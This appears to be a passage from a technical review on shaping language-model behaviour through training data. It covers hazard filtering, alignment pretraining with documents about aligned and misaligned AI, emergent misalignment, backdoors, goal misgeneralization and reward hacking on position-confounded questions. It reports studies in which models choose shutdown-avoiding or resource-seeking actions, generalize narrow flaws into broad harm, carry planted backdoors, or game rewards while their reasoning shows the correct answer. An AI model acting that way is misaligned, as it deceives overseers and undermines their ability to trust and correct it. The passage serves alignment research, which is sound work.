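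This protection is modest in absolute terms, because each attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the harder part for an attacker is finding good training data. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. That argument is weaker for knowledge that is available in published papers.

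### Anthropic's experiment and later practice

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They first compared six classifiers on documents that language models had written for the test. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of harmful content, did best, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96 out of 1. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

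Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues combined it with a smaller model in a two-step filter. A language model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the documents used to test the classifiers. Developers therefore need to train models on the filtered data before trusting a classifier's test score.

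The small classifier worked better alone. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since chance is 25%, this removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on MMLU, code and prose did not fall significantly, while the results for mathematics were noisy. Stricter thresholds mainly harmed performance in chemistry and biology. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so the experiment is weak evidence about models with much more weapons knowledge.

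It is hard to tell how widely developers use such filters or how well they work. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the documents that accompany new models often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computation the filtering took. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other unsuitable content, along with sensitive personal data. Its developer still plans to add filters aimed at individual harms.

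### Precision and recall when hazardous documents are rare

The precision of a filter is the share of the removed documents that are hazardous, and its recall is the share of the hazardous documents that it removes. Let π be the share of the corpus that is hazardous, r the recall, and f the share of harmless documents that the filter removes by mistake. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When hazardous documents are rare, even a filter with a low false positive rate can remove many more harmless documents than hazardous ones. In a test by O'Brien and colleagues, a list of terms flagged 98% of the hazardous documents (its recall), and 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous (its precision). But 36% of all the documents in that test were hazardous. The share in a web corpus is far smaller, so the list's precision would probably be lower there.

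Suppose that 1,000 documents in a corpus of one million are hazardous. The first row of the table assumes that the list flags 8.42% of all documents, as it did in pretraining, and catches the same share of hazardous ones as it did in the test. The second row adds a classifier with a high threshold and assumes that it catches 90% of the hazardous documents it reads. The researchers' mildest filter of this kind removed 0.94% of pretraining documents.

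| Filter | Hazardous removed | Harmless removed | Hazardous left | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of terms only | 982 | 83,218 | 18 | 1.2% | 98% |
| List, then classifier | 884 | 8,516 | 116 | 9.4% | 88% |

The classifier spares about 75,000 harmless documents but lets through six times as many hazardous ones. To reach 50% precision without losing recall, the list would have to flag fewer than one harmless document in 1,000.

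A developer with plenty of text could replace the lost volume by collecting about 9% more documents, but the lost content is harder to replace because the filter's mistakes are concentrated in legitimate science. Its list of terms includes "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies", so it would remove a page about organ transplants that contained two such terms. As with dialects, the developer can set aside documents on neighbouring subjects before filtering and check what share the filter keeps.

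A filter with high recall can also miss many hazardous documents. The pretraining corpus in the experiment had about 410 million documents. At the same invented rate, the list alone would miss about 7,300 hazardous ones, and the list with the classifier would miss about 48,000. If many of these covered the same few facts, a model might still see enough examples to learn them. The number missed also grows with the size of the corpus, so a filter strict enough for a small training run may be too loose for a large one.

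Filtering takes little computation compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their two-stage filter added 0.83% to the arithmetic operations needed for training. Its share of processor time was larger. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors, or roughly 2,900 processor-hours, compared with 15,600 for training one model. Changing the threshold later takes much more computation, because the developer has to train another model to see the effect.

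### Removing words instead of documents

A long medical article may contain only a few hazardous sentences, and an otherwise harmless page may contain one. Rathi and Radford therefore tried removing individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. In their most effective version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder, and the model never had to predict the original.

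For the same increase in medical loss, removing tokens harmed performance on biology less than removing documents. With token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, had a medical loss that an unfiltered model would reach with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and token filtering lowered biology scores slightly.

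When the researchers introduced mistakes by reversing a small share of the classifier's labels, the filter became much less effective. Lowering the threshold can compensate by removing more text, provided the model is large enough to learn the wanted skills from what remains. However, the stricter filters also raised the loss on harmless text.

Some knowledge is too useful to withhold from everyone. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and giving trusted users one that includes the removed knowledge. The developer could make the second model by training the first on the removed text, instead of training a new model from scratch.

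### What filtering cannot prevent

A model can use information in its prompt even if it never learned it in training. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions based on biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as nanochat did with rare facts. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so it complements filtering, but no combination of methods withstood fine-tuning and supplied text used together.

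The researchers reply that a model adds little by repeating a passage that a person can find by searching. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less convincing when a model can collect many papers and work out how their results fit together.

A model might also infer missing knowledge from the text that remains. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this as an open question, and points to cybersecurity, where attack and defence require similar skills. Filters find text about a subject, which is not always the text that teaches the capability. Models can also combine simple operations into longer solutions, so removing a description of a procedure may achieve little if the model knows every step and can work out the order. Filtering should be more reliable for facts that someone had to discover by experiment, such as the effect of a particular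 mutation.

It is also unclear whether filtering will work in the largest models. Rathi and Radford found that it became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn from a handful of missed examples or from a search result. They argue that filtering would still help in that case, because the model would need to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject, giving a monitoring system more text in which to detect misuse. This benefit depends on the monitoring system having access to the reasoning, which a developer cannot ensure once others have downloaded the model.

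### The case for keeping some bad data

Removing undesirable text can make a model's behaviour harder to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about one billion parameters on C4 and text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with many abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25%, with two seeds for each mixture.

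They then tried three ways to make the models less toxic. The first was prompting them to write respectful text. The second was DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The third was steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it as the model writes. The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 and loss on ordinary web text.

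| Correction | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on some 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model at first, but less toxic after every correction. Strong steering exaggerates the difference because it also raised the 4chan model's loss much more. At similar losses, which make the comparison fairer, the C4 model had a toxicity of 19.8 with strong steering (loss 2.88), and the 4chan model had a toxicity of 8.2 with medium steering (loss 2.85).

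Li and colleagues suggest that a model with few toxic examples represents toxicity along directions it also uses for other concepts, so steering the model away from toxicity damages those concepts too. Simple classifiers detected toxicity better from the internal activity of a model trained with 25% 4chan text, but only by about one percentage point on average. The benefit for steering was greatest with 10% 4chan text and shrank at higher shares. The best share could be quite different for a larger model or another kind of undesirable text.

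O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this result differs from their own because toxicity is a disposition rather than specialized knowledge. Specialized knowledge comes from a small set of documents, and a model cannot state precise facts it never learned, but it can write an insult using words it has seen in harmless sentences. The researchers also tested models that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed. Those models resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than unfiltered ones, and were more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of the unwanted behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

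Filtering knowledge out of training data does not necessarily make refusals harder to teach. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not refuse noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. They think the token-filtered model only had to recognize unfamiliar words. But the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so they might be difficult to train to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

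A developer can therefore strictly filter out text on hazardous biology and still keep some abusive text. How much to keep should depend on toxicity measured after post-training, because a test before post-training would have favoured the C4 model, which turned out to be harder to correct.

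## Using data to shape how a model behaves

Filtering seems to work less well for dispositions than for specialized knowledge, so developers can also add documents that describe the behaviour they want. Such documents change which actions small models choose, and part of the change survives post-training. The evidence is weaker for large models that go through extensive reinforcement learning.

In this section, a model is aligned if it tends to act as its developers and users intend, and misaligned if it tends to deceive them, gather power or resist their control.

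### How a description can become a tendency

Suppose a corpus contains many reports of AI systems that find a mistake in their own work and tell their operators. To predict these reports well, a model has to learn that an AI system in this position usually admits the mistake. If a prompt later begins "You are an AI assistant" and describes a mistake the assistant made, this association makes an honest continuation more probable. The reports only state facts about AI systems, but they affect the model's own answers because the prompt puts the model in the same role.

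*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an experiment on reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the intended task. Training on documents that said language models often reward hack made models do it more, and training on documents that said the opposite made them do it less.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, build on a broader version of the idea. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speakers, or personas, each with its own values and habits. Post-training then assembles the assistant from some of them. In a simplified form, the probability that the assistant takes a misaligned action is

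s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + …

where each s is the weight of one persona in the assistant's behaviour and each m is how often that persona misbehaves. Suppose there are two personas, a careful one that misbehaves 5% of the time and a careless one that does so 80% of the time. If their weights are 70% and 30%, the assistant misbehaves in 27.5% of cases. If added documents shift the weights to 95% and 5%, the rate falls to about 9%, although neither persona has changed.

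### A controlled test in pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI has such an effect. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The four conditions differed in what the training data said about AI:

- The unfiltered data contained whatever the web says about AI.
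- For the filtered data, a list of terms removed documents about AI or about intelligent machines that behave badly. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents, and the researchers replaced them with repeats of the remaining text.
- The third dataset added synthetic documents about misaligned AI systems to the unfiltered data, at about 1% of the tokens.
- The fourth added the same proportion of synthetic documents about aligned AI systems.

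To measure the effect, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The misaligned action usually offers a practical benefit, such as more resources or protection from being shut down.

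The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts. For each of these questions, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI system faces a similar situation and acts well, and about as many in which it acts badly. These news reports, research papers, lectures and stories often explained why the AI system had rejected the alternative. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect carries over to new questions.

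After measuring the pretrained models, the researchers gave all four the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations and 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose the misaligned action. The post-training results are for prompts without any general instruction about how to behave.

| Training data | Matched questions, before post-training | Held-out questions, before post-training | Matched questions, after post-training | Held-out questions, after post-training |
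|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Misaligned documents added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Aligned documents added | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |

Before post-training, adding aligned documents reduced misaligned choices far more than filtering did, and the improvement carried over to the held-out questions. The misaligned documents had a small effect on the matched questions and none on the held-out ones.

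The first two rows are hard to interpret. The researchers presented every question with the options in both orders, so a model that ignored the content would score 50%. The unfiltered model scored close to that, and it also had the strongest tendency to choose an option because of its position. Ordinary web text about AI may therefore have given the model a slight preference for misaligned actions, or it may only have made its choices less consistent.

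Post-training narrowed the gap between the unfiltered model and the one with aligned documents from 36 percentage points to 22. The gap was about as large (34% versus 9%) when the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The benefit of filtering shrank from 14 points to 4.

The model trained with misaligned documents became better behaved than the unfiltered one, which would be surprising if models simply imitated their training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes such behaviour easier to correct in post-training, as with the forum text in the toxicity experiment.

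### When to add the documents, and what they cost

Tice and colleagues also trained versions that received synthetic documents only late in training. Some received them during midtraining, and others after midtraining, in an additional billion tokens that were half synthetic. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the matched questions.

| Documents | When the model saw them | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After post-training |
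|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9 | 13 |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6 | 24 |
| Aligned | After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 1 | 15 |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 51 | 27 |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67 | 45 |
| Misaligned | After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 74 | 46 |

Before post-training, the documents that the model saw last had the largest effect. After post-training, the aligned documents worked best when the model had seen them throughout training. The researchers conclude that midtraining provides most of the benefit, but this depends on the prompt. Midtraining alone achieved about 81% of the full reduction when the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, but only about half without that instruction. The later addition achieved about 90% of the full reduction even without the instruction.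 Late documents also cost much less to make and test, since the developer can reuse an existing model. Generating about a billion tokens cost roughly $500.

Minder and colleagues found a greater advantage for starting early. They inserted short first-person comments by the future assistant into about 10% of their pretraining documents, judging the text against a constitution, or written set of principles. The comments made up only about 0.55% of the tokens. Including them throughout training made models with 3 billion parameters follow the constitution more closely and make better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Adding them only during midtraining had little effect on either, but it was enough to make the models better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

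The two studies differ in what they added and what they tested, so they do not show when a developer should start. Minder and colleagues also found that third-person comments did little to improve smaller models' adherence to the constitution. The third-person documents in the other study may have worked because they described situations very similar to those in the test questions.

Adding aligned documents throughout training lowered the average score on seven capability tests from 49% to 45%. The two versions that added them late scored 47%. Some individual scores fell further than the average. With documents added throughout, PIQA fell from 66% to 55% and ARC-Easy from 85% to 74%. But when the researchers added the same documents to the filtered corpus, those two scores hardly changed and GSM8K fell from 35% to 24%. These uneven losses could be due to differences between training runs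 as much as to the documents, and each condition was run only once.

### How far the results reach

The two-option questions list the possible actions, so the model only has to pick one. During a long task, a model has to notice that it could deceive someone before it can decline to, and it may face pressure from earlier steps. Models with 6.9 billion parameters were too weak for realistic tests of that kind.

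The questions also make the approved answer fairly obvious. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the questions distinguish aligned from misaligned answers. It also shows that a capable model can give either on request, so a good score is weak evidence of what the model would do when its actions have real consequences.

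Another limit is that the documents closely match the questions. The aligned dataset contained about two million tokens for each matched question. The held-out questions had no matching documents, but the same model wrote them in the same format, and they cover similar risks. Good results on them show that the effect extends to new questions, but not necessarily to new kinds of situations.

Tice and colleagues' other tests suggest a fairly narrow effect. The aligned documents barely changed results on a questionnaire about five broad personality traits. Two collections of stories about well-behaved AI characters reduced misaligned choices much less than the targeted documents did. The stories contained fewer tokens about AI behaviour and were less similar to the test questions, so it is unclear which difference mattered. The experiment also covered only one model size, so a much larger model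 might need more or less than the same 1%.

### Narrow training data with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change dispositions that its examples never mention. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on conversations in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general prompts. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, and it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

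Two control datasets help isolate the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so coding examples in general were not responsible. Models fine-tuned on insecure code in conversations that presented it as educational did not become misaligned either, so the flawed code was not sufficient on its own. The remaining difference is what the answers imply about the assistant. Giving flawed code to someone who wants working software suggests carelessness or malice, while giving it to someone teaching a security course does not.

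The persona account can explain why this matters. In the earlier example, the careful persona had a weight of 95% and the careless one 5%. Suppose the careless persona is twice as likely as the careful one to give each harmful answer in the fine-tuning data. By Bayes' rule, five such answers would multiply the odds in its favour by 32, raising its weight to 63% and the rate of misaligned actions on any subject to 52%. An answer that both personas are equally likely to give, such as a flawed program for a security class, would leave the weights unchanged. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the calculation illustrates how examples about one subject could affect all the others.

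Other models and datasets have produced similar results. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, after fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 50%. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 41%. These rates are hard to compare because the experiments used different data and test questions.

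Later work looked for the change inside the models. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B with very few added parameters and extracted a single direction in its internal activity that corresponded to misalignment. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that pushing the original model in this direction caused misalignment in up to 50% of its answers, and that removing the direction from the fine-tuned model removed the misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that models trained on different narrow datasets converge on nearly the same direction.

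*Knowingly Wrong* also cites an argument that models learn the broad change because it is easier than the narrow one. To give bad advice only about medicine, a model has to learn both to change its answers and to limit that change to medical questions. Becoming generally harmful fits the training examples just as well without requiring the model to learn that limit.

This explanation agrees with the persona account, but neither is complete. In the Llama experiment, steering the fine-tuned model towards honesty, using a direction taken from the original model, reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 41% to between 21% and 24%. Loss of honesty was therefore at most part of the change.

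Aligned documents in pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each dataset, and none consistently resisted better than the others. A model that had seen aligned documents throughout pretraining recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

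Developers can also cause this misalignment without using harmful examples. *Knowingly Wrong* cites cases that arose from reward hacking, and one that arose from rewards with no harmful content. It also cites evidence that mixing in other data, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, can hide the misalignment from general tests while it still appears on prompts that resemble the original training data. Tests of a fine-tuned model should therefore include such prompts.

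### Does post-training decide the outcome?

If narrow fine-tuning can override what a model learned in pretraining, a developer might reasonably put all the effort into post-training. Comparisons with ordinary models give this approach some support. The model that had seen aligned documents throughout chose misaligned actions on 13% of the matched questions. OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B, whose developers had not added those documents, came close after post-training, at 17% and 15%. The OLMo models also had different pretraining data and were more capable, so the comparison cannot show that post-training made the difference, but it does show that a developer can reach similar scores without alignment pretraining.

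*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios led to improvements across dozens of tests, including in domains that the training did not cover. The improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. Post-training can therefore broadly improve a model's behavior as well as worsen it.

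*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that later training can override earlier documents. The models in the study assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One group trained on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both groups then trained on 8,192 examples in which the fairest crew was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted either motive.

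In cases where the motives conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after training on the charter documents. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced that rate to 13%. In the opposite experiment, making 2% of the examples favour the charter reduced profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the model that had switched to favouring profit still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

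Two further results show how much the documents depended on later examples:

- When fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, the charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters. Replacing worked examples of those two rules in the documents with general descriptions reduced the gains.
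- In a further model, midtraining increased charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

The setting is artificial, and most conditions used only one training run. Still, the sensitivity to conflicting examples appeared in models with 12 billion to about 110 billion parameters, much larger than in the pretraining experiment. Baines and colleagues also cite OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during post-training for reasoning, and that midtraining did not clearly improve results on more realistic tests.

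Other evidence suggests that early training leaves a more persistent trace. Tice and colleagues cite work by Ji and colleagues (2025) in which models resisted further training and reverted to tendencies from pretraining. Tice and colleagues tested for this reversion by fine-tuning their own post-trained models on 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment in every model stayed near its level at the end of post-training. If post-training had only covered up the earlier tendencies, misalignment in the unfiltered model should have risen back towards 45%. This is evidence against easy reversion in these models, though larger models or other kinds of fine-tuning could give different results.

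Minder and colleagues found that the value of early training depends on suitable post-training. The comments they used in early training reduced misaligned choices in moral dilemmas only if the post-training conversations were written in a similar way. Increasing the share of safety conversations from 0% to 60% improved resistance to jailbreaks but had little effect on the comments' advantage in moral dilemmas. Further fine-tuning on chemistry weakened alignment in every model, and adding 5% safety examples restored most of it.

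Work at Anthropic supports using both stages. Researchers there trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about the values they wanted the models to have, then fine-tuned them on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples. At every amount of fine-tuning, models trained on the documents were misaligned less often than models that were not. Baines and colleagues report that *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) also found that documents about a constitution improved behaviour on unfamiliar agentic tests, and that the gains could persist through reinforcement learning.

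The disagreement is partly about which situations post-training covers. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, attributes misbehaviour in earlier Claude models largely to training that was mostly chat and included no use of software tools. This training had worked for chat but did not carry over to agentic tasks. In a smaller-scale repetition, more alignment training of this kind reduced agentic misalignment only slightly.

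The experiments suggest that post-training usually outweighs earlier training documents when its examples clearly favour one kind of behaviour. The documents matter more when the examples are ambiguous or don't cover a situation, but developers cannot count on them to fill every gap. Before producing more documents, a developer should look for fine-tuning examples and rewards that contradict the intended behaviour, since even 2% may undo the documents' effect.

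### Does scale help?

Work by Souly and colleagues (2025), which Tice and colleagues mention, indicates that a small number of documents, nearly constant across model sizes, can implant a behaviour. It is less clear whether alignment as a whole becomes easier with scale.

In the experiments by Minder and colleagues, the advantage of early comments over midtraining comments on the moral dilemmas was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 for a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and because the larger model also trained on more tokens, the effect of model size can't be separated from that of training length.

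In the preprint *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) proposes that the relationship between truthfulness and reasoning changes as models grow. Amin compares successive sizes in a model family and divides the change in TruthfulQA score by the change in HellaSwag score. A negative ratio means that truthfulness falls as reasoning improves, and a positive one means that they rise together. Across 63 models, Amin reports that the ratio is negative for small models and positive for large ones in most families. The size at which it changes sign ranges from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters.

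The main correlation, −0.989, comes from only eight Pythia models. Any two scores that move steadily in opposite directions as models grow will be strongly negatively correlated, whether or not one affects the other. The eight models include one with 12 billion parameters, which is above the size of about 3.5 billion where Amin places the change for this family. The uncertainty interval for that estimate extends to 13.4 billion, beyond the largest Pythia model.

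Amin argues that developers can avoid the conflict through wider models or better data. Dividing the scores by model width turns the correlations positive, but Amin acknowledges that dividing two scores by the same growing number can create a positive correlation by itself. The evidence for better data includes a comparison of two generations of Qwen models, which differed in more than their data. TruthfulQA scores also only partly measure disposition. The preprint suggests a pattern worth testing, but it is weak evidence that scale makes models honest.

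Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks how much effort it takes to correct a particular problem in models of different sizes. The preprint models this effort as

B = a × N^α

where B is, for example, the computation needed to bring the rate of false answers below a fixed level, and N is the number of parameters. If a developer's budget grows in proportion to N, an exponent below 1 means that the correction takes a shrinking share of it. An exponent above 1 means that the share keeps growing.

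Canale fixed the analysis method in advance and tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The last column of the table shows how many times as much computation the largest model would need as the smallest, calculated from each fitted exponent. An exponent of 1 would give 144.

| Problem | Exponent | Canale's verdict | Computation, largest relative to smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | Scaling helps | 0.8 |
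| Misaligned stated dispositions | 0.48 | Scaling helps | 11 |
| Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear | 0.89 | Undetermined | 83 |

If computation per training example is proportional to model size, the second row implies that the largest model needed about one thirteenth as many examples as the smallest to correct its stated dispositions. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor. General safety training that did not use the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five model sizes.

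Even the favourable exponents may not hold for larger models, because the slopes approached 1 at the upper end of the range. Canale shows why this can happen when total effort is the sum of the effort spent on several problems. If the total is 100N^0.5 + N^1.2, with N in billions of parameters, the first term dominates around one billion parameters and effort grows with an exponent of about 0.51. The exponent rises to 0.89 at 1,000 billion parameters and 1.10 at 10,000 billion. A developer who fitted a single power law to the small models would wrongly conclude that the effort of correction per parameter will keep falling.

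The pilot used two-option tests, one training method per problem and, for most of its results, one family of models. Results for false answers and stated dispositions were similar in a second family, but the result for stated dispositions depended on that family's smallest model. Canale makes no claim about which exponents apply to today's most capable models. In earlier studies that the preprint reviews, larger models were more sycophantic and more vulnerable to poisoned training data, but their confidence matched their accuracy better. A developer should therefore measure each kind of behaviour separately at every size that is practical to train, and repeat the measurements on the final model.

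## Checking whether the model learned the intended rule

Models with equal loss on the same corpus can follow different rules and behave differently when conditions change. To find out which rule a model has learned, a developer needs to test it on cases where the candidate rules would produce different outputs.

### When the data allow more than one rule

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate

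β − 1/D

where β is the transmission rate per day and D is the number of days for which an infected person remains infectious. Early case counts reveal this difference, but not β or D separately.

Suppose one forecast uses β = 0.3 and D = 10, and another uses β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both give a rate of 0.2, or growth of about 22% a day, so they fit the first weeks equally well. In the standard epidemic model, the largest share of people infected at the same time is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD. The first forecast has an R of 3 and peaks at 30% of the population, while the second has an R of 1.4 and peaks below 5%. Measuring how long patients remain infectious would help distinguish the two forecasts, but collecting more case counts from the same weeks would not.

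D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real medical data. They built 1,000 simple models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so the models could rely on different ones and still do about equally well on British test data. Their accuracy varied much more on participants classed as non-British, and the British scores hardly predicted which models would do well on that group (rank correlation 0.135).

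Sometimes the wrong rule scores better on the training data than the intended one. For example, an image classifier came to rely on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious skin lesions. A classifier that ignored the ink would have scored worse on similar photographs. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, both rules score equally well, so the data don't determine which one the model learns.

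Retraining a model with several random seeds can reveal underspecification, because the resulting models may score equally on ordinary tests but differently on unusual ones. Agreement between the models is less informative, since training may favour the same unintended rule every time.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example of such a rule comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right and only reaching it earned a reward. When they placed the coin at random, the agents still avoided the obstacles but, with every seed, generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

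The reward had been correct on every training level, but trying to reach the coin and always moving right had led to it equally often. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. A developer could easily miss the failure because the agent looks competent.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and raising that share reduced it further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent still found coins placed anywhere else. The training levels therefore didn't have to include every coin position the agent would later encounter.

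The 2% figure is specific to CoinRun, and small amounts of variety do not always work so well. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agents learned to go to that corner. When the researchers then placed it at random within a region around the corner, the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

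### Language models that learned to answer A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created a similar ambiguity for language models. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. One group of models saw the correct answer in varying positions. For the other group, it was always option A, so solving the problem and simply choosing A earned the same reward.

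On 135 new questions with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 67% of the time after training on examples in which the position of the correct answer varied. After training on examples in which A was always correct, it chose A 99% of the time and was right 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. The same change in training data lowered Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen models mostly continued to solve the problems, but one of them was smaller than the Llama model, so size alone does not explain which models learned the shortcut of choosing A.

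Many models worked out the correct answer before choosing the wrong option. In one example, a model calculated a price difference of $2, which was option D, and then answered A. The table shows the percentage of questions on which GPT-4.1-mini judged that the written reasoning supported the correct answer but the model chose another option. The last column shows the results after 200 more training steps with varied answer positions.

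| Model | Varied positions | Always A | Always A, then varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 42.7 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7 | 65.9 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0 | 10.1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.2 | 29.1 | 11.1 |

A stricter method compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one and gave 19% instead of 66% for the 3B model trained on A. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but both methods show a large increase. Judged by accuracy alone, these models would have seemed to have lost their mathematical ability.

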